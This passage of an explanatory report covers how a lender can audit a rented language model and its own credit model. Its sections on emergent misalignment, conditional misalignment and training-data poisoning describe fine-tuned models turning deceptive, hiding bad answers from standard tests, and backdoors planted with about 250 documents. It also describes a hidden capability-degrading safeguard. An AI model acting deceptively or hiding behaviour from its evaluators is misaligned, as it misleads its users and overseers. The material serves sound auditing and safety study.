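Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running a test like this every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Their own method, which compares the average log probabilities of the first token, would cost $0.14 and also detected smaller changes. But it works only on endpoints that return those probabilities, which were 23% of the ones they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs.

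Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without them by using the near-ties that make replies unstable. They search for prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, so that the reply at temperature zero alternates between them. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Using at most five such prompts per endpoint and sampling each three times a day, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model.

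These methods assume that the supplier treats test messages like any others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines suppliers that do not. They might send only some requests to a cheaper model, or use the genuine model only for questions they recognise from benchmarks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that benchmark scores alone cannot reveal this partial substitution. It proposes checking where the API's output ranks among outputs from a trusted copy of the model. If the API is running the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread.

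The evidence of substitution is strongest for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", used in 187 academic papers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of other models, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support a claim about which model is running but cannot prove it or show that the seller meant to deceive. The lender can avoid most of this risk by buying from the developer or a distributor that the developer acknowledges.

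A supplier could also provide evidence that customers can check, which is called verifiable inference. *DiFR* (2025) relies on a shared random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a reply. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can regenerate the reply from that seed and should get nearly the same tokens. Cryptographic proofs could provide this evidence without revealing the weights, but the zkLLM system takes several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster method, TOPLOC, still needs the supplier to cooperate. For a closed model, the lender can ask for such evidence but cannot produce it alone.

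### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

A supplier can also serve the model it names but deliberately weaken some of the answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its announcement listed three areas in which filters would pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. These were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The 319-page system card described a fourth area that the announcement left out, the development of frontier language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would not know.

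*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage. Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which alter the model's activations) and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about developers willing to break those terms. It later explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false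 positives.

Researchers objected that they could no longer interpret their own results. According to *AI Waves 13*, the platform alphaXiv pointed out that someone whose experiment failed could not tell whether the idea, the implementation or the provider was to blame. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* added that users could not report false positives they never saw, and that Anthropic could widen the safeguard without anyone noticing. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, wrote that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

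By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests, too, would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also said that the visible filter would have to be broader and block more harmless requests, so its argument for secrecy had some merit. The revised system card omits the original passage and describes the first version only briefly, as a runtime modification of the model's capabilities.

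Customers had little chance of detecting the safeguard themselves. The model's name was correct, and the replies carried no notice. Because the safeguard was there from launch, nobody had an earlier sample to compare. A random sample of 200 requests from all of Fable 5's traffic would have had only a 6% chance of including any that the safeguard affected. A company developing its own language models might have noticed weak answers about its training code, but it could easily have attributed them to the difficulty of the work. People found out because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. The lender's assistant, which answers questions about loans, would almost never have triggered the safeguard.

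### Visible fallback and benchmark scores

The lender can count how often a visible safeguard acts. By default, the Fable 5 API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason. Customers can instead opt in to automatic fallback, and the response then shows that another model answered. The lender should log any block reason or fallback for every message. If the share of fallbacks rises from 0.1% to 2%, the lender will know that the service has changed, even if the model identifier is the same.

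Fallback also makes published scores harder to use. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a much larger effect on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when its refused questions went to Opus 4.8, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score is useful to customers who have enabled fallback, and the second to those who have not. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private tests at all because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days.

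### The serving faults of 2025

Accidents can have similar effects. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse:

- **Routing:** From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent more of them there, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.
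- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.
- **Dropped words:** An update in late August exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. An earlier workaround had been masking the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers could not have confirmed or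 refuted this by testing, because tests can detect a difference but not its cause.

### The lender's weekly check

The lender writes 25 prompts based on common customer messages and collects ten replies to each when it approves the model. It then repeats all 250 requests every week, sending one about every 40 minutes so the sample covers busy and quiet periods. This adds 13,000 messages a year, or 0.65% of its traffic. It keeps its system prompt and settings fixed during the test, including any date its software inserts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two or three a year.

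| Change | Test replies affected per week | Result | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model under the same name | All 250 | Alarm very likely; less certain if the models are closely related | Supplier's changelog |
| Coarser rounding of the weights | All 250 | Alarm likely within a few weeks, unless the change is mild | Next-word probabilities, if available |
| Misrouting of 0.8% of requests | About 2 | Probably no alarm | Complaints; supplier's incident reports |
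| Foreign characters in 1 reply in 1,000 | Usually none | Probably no alarm | Automatic search of all live replies |
| A hidden filter on messages about gambling | None, if no test prompt mentions gambling | No alarm | A test prompt about gambling |

The check would have missed the misrouting even at its peak, because the lender sends only one or two test messages an hour. Searching live replies would be a better way to catch stray characters. The lender answers about 5,500 messages a day, so a fault in one reply per 1,000 would appear five or six times on the first day.

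The gambling filter presents the lender with the same kind of problem as Fable 5. Repeating the same 25 prompts more often would never reveal the filter. The lender should add prompts on rare subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm. It should also compare the replies to each prompt separately, because a change in ten replies could go unnoticed in a total of 250.

Gao and colleagues measured their detection rates on short continuations of Wikipedia text, so the rates for the lender's messages may differ. The lender can check by sending its 25 prompts to an older version of the supplier's model. If that does not set off the alarm, the lender needs more prompts or more replies before it can treat a week without an alarm as evidence that the model has not changed.

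## Inspecting the training data

Once an operator knows which model is running, it can examine the model's training data. The lender holds all 200,000 loan records used to train its credit model and can check any of them. The language model's training data are harder to examine because the dataset is far too large to read and the supplier probably keeps it confidential.

### Where the records came from

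The lender first divides its data into parts and writes down the origin of each one.

| Part | Source and dates | Permission to use it | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application forms | Website and branches, 2016–2025 | Privacy notice | Nobody; applicants typed the answers |
| Credit histories | Bought from a credit bureau, 2019–2025 | Bureau contract | The bureau |
| Reason for borrowing | Free text on the form, 2016–2025 | Privacy notice | Two clerks sorted it into 12 categories |
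| Repaid or defaulted | Lender's accounts, 2016–2025 | Lender's own records | Software: default means 90 days overdue |

This exposes several problems before anyone opens a record. Loans from before 2019 have no credit history. The bureau's contract may let the lender look up applicants but not train a model on the results. A loan granted last month cannot be 90 days overdue, so the software counts it as good. The lender should leave out loans too recent to judge.

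Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that organisations have spent years on bias audits and model transparency while largely ignoring where their data come from. Provenance is hard to reconstruct later. If the clerks who labelled the data have left, nobody may remember whether they filed a boiler repair under "home improvement" or "emergency".

### Checking the records themselves

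A lender can check coverage by comparing the past borrowers in its training data with the people it expects to score. If 3,000 of the 200,000 past borrowers were self-employed and 5% of them defaulted, the model learned about self-employed defaulters from 150 people. That is an average of 15 in each of ten regions, too few to support a claim about any one region.

**Duplicates.** If the lender moved to new software in 2021 and copied some loans twice, one copy may end up in the training data and the other in the test data. The model can then score well on those loans by remembering them. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models trained on BBC articles, the training data contained complete copies of 4,752 of the 4,966 test documents (95.69%). It reports no exact copies in a deduplicated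 collection of 1,466,132 documents, but exact matching can miss an article that differs by one corrected word.

To estimate how many labels are wrong, two members of staff can independently check 400 random records against the original paperwork. If they find 12 wrong labels, the error rate is about 3%, or 6,000 of 200,000 records, with a plausible range of roughly 3,000 to 10,000. Software can search all the records for impossible values, such as an applicant aged 203. Formatting faults are also worth searching for, since malformed training data caused some of Claude's replies in Russian.

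**Leaked answers.** A field leaks the answer if its value depends on what happened after the lending decision. "Number of reminder letters" predicts default very well, but it is always zero when someone applies. The lender should record when each field gets its value and be suspicious of any single field that predicts default almost perfectly.

**Proxies.** Deleting a protected trait such as sex from the data leaves other fields that can reveal it. Suppose 20,000 of a lender's borrowers gave their sex in a survey, and 55% were men. The lender trains a small classifier to guess sex from the fields that the credit model reads. Always guessing "man" would be right 55% of the time, so if the classifier is right 72% of the time, the fields reveal a good deal about sex. If accuracy drops to 58% without the field for part-time work, that field is the main proxy. The lender can tell whether the credit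 model treats women worse because of it only by comparing the model's decisions and errors for men and women.

### Applicants who never got a loan

The lender's records include only people who received a loan, so they don't show the largest gap in the data. Suppose 40,000 people with a recent missed payment applied. Staff lent to 5,000 of them, mostly people who mentioned savings that the form did not ask about. Of these borrowers, 400 (8%) defaulted. A model trained on these records will predict a default rate of about 8% for people with a recent missed payment.

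If the other 35,000 would have defaulted 30% of the time, the true rate for the whole group is about 27%. No one can tell from the 200,000 records whether the rate is 27% or 8%. Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version assumes that they would have behaved like accepted applicants who gave the same answers. That assumption fails here because the staff chose people who had savings, which the records omit.

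The lender could ask the credit bureau how refused applicants repaid other lenders, though this covers only those who found credit elsewhere. It could also lend to 500 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If 150 default, it can estimate the default rate for this group at 30%, give or take 4 points. At an average loss of $2,000, those defaults would cost $300,000, and 150 people would have debts they could not repay. A sample of 100 would be cheaper, but the margin of error would be 9 points. If the lender does none of this, it should say that its model's accuracy is unknown for people its staff used to refuse.

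### Data too large to read

Unlike most suppliers of language models, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A person reading one document per second would need about 100 years to read them all.

Inspectors begin with composition statistics, which give the share of the data from each source, language or period. These can show, for example, that the data contains almost no Welsh, or nothing written after a certain date. But they are a poor guide to which data matters most. The last stage of OLMo's training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions, used only 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total.

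To find a particular phrase, inspectors need a search index. The index for OLMo's training data uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. An inspector can check the middle of the list, see whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeat the process in that half. Searching 4.6 trillion positions this way takes about 42 steps.

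### How OLMoTrace connects an answer to its training data

OLMoTrace uses this index to find passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It works in five steps:

1. **Find matches.** Starting from each word of the answer, the software finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data. It discards runs that sit inside longer ones, cut a word in half or continue past the end of a sentence.
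2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run, so long runs of rare words get the lowest products. It keeps the lowest-scoring runs, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping runs, and combines extracts that come from the same document.
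5. **Rank.** It orders the documents by BM25, a standard search score that counts words shared with the question and answer and gives more weight to rare ones.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance to the conversation at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

A match shows that the text was in the training data. This helps users find copied passages or leaked test questions, and they can check a factual claim by opening the page it appears on. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Barez and colleagues show a trace of an answer about Celine Dion in which one matching run of words is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Many biographies probably contain something similar, and the model might have written the same words if any one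 of them had been missing.

The true source may also contain no match, because models can reword what they learn. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the original first.

### Estimating what each example contributed

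To find out whether a document caused an answer, a researcher could train the model again without it and compare. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for the influence of a training example z on a query q, the answer under investigation:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **L** is the loss, a number that measures the model's error on one example.
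- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It lists how much that loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
- **∇L(q)** is the same list for the query. The ᵀ turns it on its side so that the lists can be multiplied.
- **H** is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the removal of an example into a shift in the weights.

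Removing example z from a training set of n examples should raise the loss on q by about I(z, q)/n. A positive score therefore means that z helped the model on q.

Suppose a model with a single weight predicts that every borrower will pay 6 days late, the average for 100 past borrowers. The loss is half the squared error, so each gradient is the prediction minus the true value, and H is 1. The gradient is −3 for a new borrower who pays 9 days late and −4 for a past borrower who paid 10 days late. The influence is (−3) × (−4) = 12, so removing the past borrower should raise the loss on the new one by 12/100 = 0.12. Recalculating the average without that borrower gives a rise of 0.122.

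This is impractical for large models. With 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) points out that even one example's gradient takes up 16 GB. At that size, gradients for 200,000 documents would fill 3.2 million GB. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks, and that H has an inverse, which it may not.

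Researchers compress the gradients, replace H with a simpler matrix and add a small number to each diagonal entry so that the matrix has an inverse. These changes affect what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that example.

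### How well the estimates predict retraining

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked four methods of estimating the effects of training data against the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, then trained 400 further versions to see how the choice of data affected results on 50 test passages. They scored each method by correlation, where 1 means that it ranked the effects perfectly.

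| Method | How it works | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Follows each example's effect through every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Does the same approximately, in a few large segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the influence formula with a simplified H for each layer | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the influence formula with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC clearly performs best, but it needs the intermediate states of the training run, which outsiders rarely have. Computing its estimates takes about as much computation as training the model, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). *MAGIC* (2025) reports that the method's accuracy also falls when researchers remove a large share of the data, such as 20%.

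*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods predict the effect of removing a single passage. On GPT-2, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.833 with the results of retraining, and a newer method, AdamW-influence, reached 0.845 in less time. The paper also tested models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. But each model had received just 512 short passages of extra training, so the results are weak evidence about a large model's original training on trillions of tokens. Direct checks at that scale are infeasible, since *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of 50 examples on even the smallest GPT-2.

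Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples that influence methods score highest are relevant to the behaviour. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without, for example, any sentence that mentioned both Paris and France. If only the first model learned that Paris is in France, it presumably learned this from the removed sentences, and a good method should find them. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right grammatical pattern. For facts, the best figure was 35%. With one method, 66% of the top results in a Wikipedia test mentioned only one of the two names. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", all of the top ten results from a BM25 word search contained the right pattern, compared with 30% for the best influence method.

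These scores are more useful for choosing groups of data than for attributing a model's behavior to one document. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

The lender hardly needs such estimates for its credit model. If training takes a minute, it can remove every loan from one branch, retrain and see which scores change. It should repeat this with several random seeds to separate the branch's effect from chance. Retraining without each of the 200,000 loans in turn would take 139 days, but the lender rarely needs to know the effect of a single loan.

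### Traits that no reader can see in the data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators, and trained a "student" on them. The student was a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about wolves.

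Nief and colleagues then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. It mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of replies, compared with 8.9% before training, even though someone reading all 10,000 training lists would find only numbers.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect is usually absent with full fine-tuning, and that more data make it stronger. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method worked well in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

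Fragility can make the trait harder to detect. A student whose system prompt called it ChatGPT during both training and testing mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies. When tested under its usual prompt, the same student mentioned them in 0.9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that transfer between models does not require a shared base model, though sharing one helps a great deal with number lists. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared base was necessary. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any untreated student, typically by 35 points. When the two differed in starting weights and data order, 19% did, typically by less than 1 point. The difference largely disappeared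 when students learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities, a common way to train one model from another, and transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with full fine-tuning.

The teacher's numbers carry a signal, even if people cannot recognise it. Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and in one family of models this preserved 40–92% of the effect. An inspector could detect unusual frequencies by comparing them with an ordinary model's output, but would not know that they were linked to "wolf". Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed that clue by giving a model evenly distributed random numbers. They changed its favourite animal by choosing which numbers it should ignore during training. Their preliminary results suggest that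 someone who inspects a data file without the training code can miss the cause entirely.

If the lender trains a model on synthetic customer messages, it should keep provenance records of which model wrote them and under what instructions. It could then trace the messages back to a faulty model, even if every message looks normal.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Operators can sometimes see a problem in the training data without foreseeing its consequences. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the model's score for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. Someone who read the training data would have predicted insecure code, but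 probably not general dishonesty.

The same paper found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four large models it tested, so size may matter. The same examples affect models differently, so an inspector cannot tell from the data alone how far the damage will spread.

Adding good data after bad data may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. The model gave almost no bad answers in standard tests, but when the system prompt was about coding, it still gave many bad answers to two of eight questions.

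Suppose the lender plans to fine-tune a model on old staff replies, some of which steered customers away from cheaper loans. The lender could find those replies by reading the data, and should remove them before training. If it has already trained on them, it also needs to test the model's honesty on other subjects.

### A few bad documents among millions

Attackers can also plant harmful documents in training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a simple hidden behaviour in every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that the largest model had over 20 times more training data than the smallest.

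Random sampling is nearly useless against so few documents. If 250 of 100 million are bad, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%.

If 250 of 100 million training documents were false, an inspector would need to read about 1.2 million for a 95% chance of encountering one, and would then have to recognise it. By contrast, if 250 of the lender's 200,000 loan records were false, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include some. Software can search all 100 million documents, but only for patterns someone has thought to look for.

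### Questions that the data can answer

| Question | What inspection can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and may the operator use them? | The answer, if someone kept records | Anything nobody recorded |
| Whom or what do they cover? | Groups, languages and periods with too few examples | How refused applicants would have repaid |
| Did the model see the test questions? | Exact copies | Some reworded versions |
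| Did this document cause this answer? | Whether the same words appear in both | The cause, unless someone retrains the model |
| Has the model picked up an unwanted trait? | Suspicious sources and known harmful patterns | Traits with no visible sign, and how far a visible fault will spread |

The lender can answer most of the first three questions about its credit model from its own files. For the rented model, it can ask the supplier to search the training data for the lender's test messages and report only the number of matches, so the supplier would not have to reveal any of its data. If there were an exact match, the lender would know to write new tests.

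## Choosing and inspecting the architecture

A model's architecture largely determines whether anyone can read what it learned. An operator that trains its own model can take this into account before training starts. The lender could use its 200,000 loan records to train a credit model whose whole rule fits on a few pages, or an opaque one that might predict defaults better.

### Reading an additive model

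The simplest readable models are rule lists, which are short series of if-then statements, and scorecards, which add up whole-number points for a few answers. A generalised additive model is more flexible because it gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is an input, such as income, and each f is the curve that training fits to that input. β₀ is the baseline, and E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of default, p. The function g converts that probability to a scale where the terms can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

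If 5% of past borrowers defaulted, the baseline is about −2.94. The model might score one applicant like this:

| Term | Applicant's answer | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.94 |
| Recent missed payment | Yes | +0.50 |
| Debts as a share of income | 55% | +0.70 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | −0.30 |
| Income | $32,000 | +0.10 |
| Total | | −1.94 |

The total converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.94), or 12.6%. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, this applicant does not get the loan. The debts matter most, adding 0.70 to the log odds and so doubling the odds of default. Without the missed payment, that term would be about −0.01, the predicted risk would be 7.9%, and the applicant would get the loan. The lender can read all this directly from the model, whereas an opaque model would require a separate method, such as Shapley values, to estimate each input's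 contribution.

Designers can add terms for pairs of inputs, for example to let income count differently for older and younger applicants. A reader can check each pair's effect on a heat map.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. But a rule-based model in the same project had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

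Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain where this rule came from. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

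The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew ways to correct it but didn't know which other patterns might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change the weight by hand.

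Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. They describe editing the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall. Deleting the asthma field and retraining would be less reliable, because a related field, such as wheezing, could take over part of the effect.

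The model also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently recorded every normal rate as zero.

The lender's term for missed payments has a similar fault. Its value of +0.50 reflects the 8% default rate among borrowers whom staff had picked because of their savings. If trial loans suggest that the true rate is 27%, the lender can raise the term to about +1.95. The predicted risk for the applicant above would then be 38%.

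### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She writes that this need not reduce accuracy, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful fields. For example, US courts predict reoffending with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

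The algorithm that found these rules, CORELS, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also objects to keeping an opaque model and explaining it with a second one. If the explanation always matched the original, the organisation could use the explanation alone. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten. Complexity also leaves more room for human error. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

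*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, agrees that complex models are not always more accurate, but says they can be when the true relationship is complex and the data are varied and plentiful enough to reveal it. In language, for example, a scorecard that gave points for individual words would treat "I missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment" almost alike. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make those models partly readable too.

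Recent benchmarks show a gap even on tables of meaningful fields. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. CatBoost, which builds boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones), scored 1475 after tuning. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind used in the pneumonia study, scored 1236. That gap means CatBoost should win on about four datasets in five.

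The best opaque models have since moved further ahead. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists one of them, EXAONE-Tabular, at 1747 and tuned CatBoost at 1382. Kumo-Tabular, the top model on the 99-method leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), won 94.6% of its comparisons.

These results contradict any general claim that readable models are just as accurate, but Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin. On a hospital dataset with 195,901 training patients, about as many as the lender has loans, Caruana and colleagues' additive model had an AUC of 0.783, almost the same as the 0.784 of the best opaque model they tried. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data,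 particularly small datasets.

The lender should therefore train both kinds of model and compare them on loans that were not used to train either. Suppose the opaque model would prevent 40 more defaults a year while approving the same number of loans. If each default costs $2,000, the opaque model would save $80,000 a year. The lender can weigh that saving against the risk of a hidden fault like the asthma rule. Rudin suggests that the law could require this comparison from any organisation that introduces an opaque model. Her stricter proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

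The lender could also limit the depth of its boosted trees. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) treats depth as the most important setting for these models. A tree with one split uses one field, so a sum of such trees is an additive model. Allowing a second level of splits adds only terms that each combine two fields.

### What the architecture guarantees

Some properties of a model follow from its architecture, whatever weights training produces.

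**Inputs.** A credit model with no field for sex does not receive an applicant's sex directly, although other fields may reveal it. Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. If a lender's software places a customer's letter before a question about it, the model processes the letter without access to the question.

The **context limit** is the largest number of tokens a language model can process at once. With a limit of 4,096, at least 904 tokens of a 5,000-token conversation cannot affect the next word. If the software drops the oldest text first, the lost text may include the lender's instructions. Text within the limit can affect the reply, but the model may still fail to use it.

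**Permitted outputs**

A classifier that picks one of 40 approved replies may pick the wrong one, but it cannot invent an interest rate the way a language model that writes freely can.

**Monotonic effects.** Designers can force a prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell above the age of 100, probably because the data included very few patients that old. In a talk, Caruana (2022) repaired the curve with a monotonic constraint. The lender could use the same kind of constraint to ensure that another missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk if everything else stays the same. This would hold for every applicant, including kinds that no test covered. The constraint would not ensure that the effect is the right size, since the faulty value of +0.50 also satisfies it.

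Within these limits, different weights can produce opposite behaviour. If training had set the perceptron's weights to −2, −1 and 2 instead of 2, 1 and −1, the same architecture and threshold would refuse only applicants with no missed payment, low debts and a long time in the job. Fine-tuning can likewise switch a language model from writing secure code to writing insecure code, with no layer added or removed.

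The table compares typical versions of three models that the lender might use.

| | Additive credit model | Boosted-tree credit model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 20 curves with 30 steps each, plus a baseline | 1,000 trees, each six questions deep | 32 layers |
| Numbers set by training | 601 | About 127,000 | 7 billion |
| What a reader can check | The whole rule, and the effect of any edit | Any single tree, and the 6,000 answers that produce one applicant's score | The form of the computation, and any single weight |
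| What stays unclear | Whether the patterns are causal | The overall rule | The rule behind almost any reply |

### What a language model's architecture tells an operator

Size and number of layers help an operator estimate costs. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives a formula for the number of operations needed to train a model on one token. Running the model takes about a third as many:

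operations per token ≈ 2P + 4LdN

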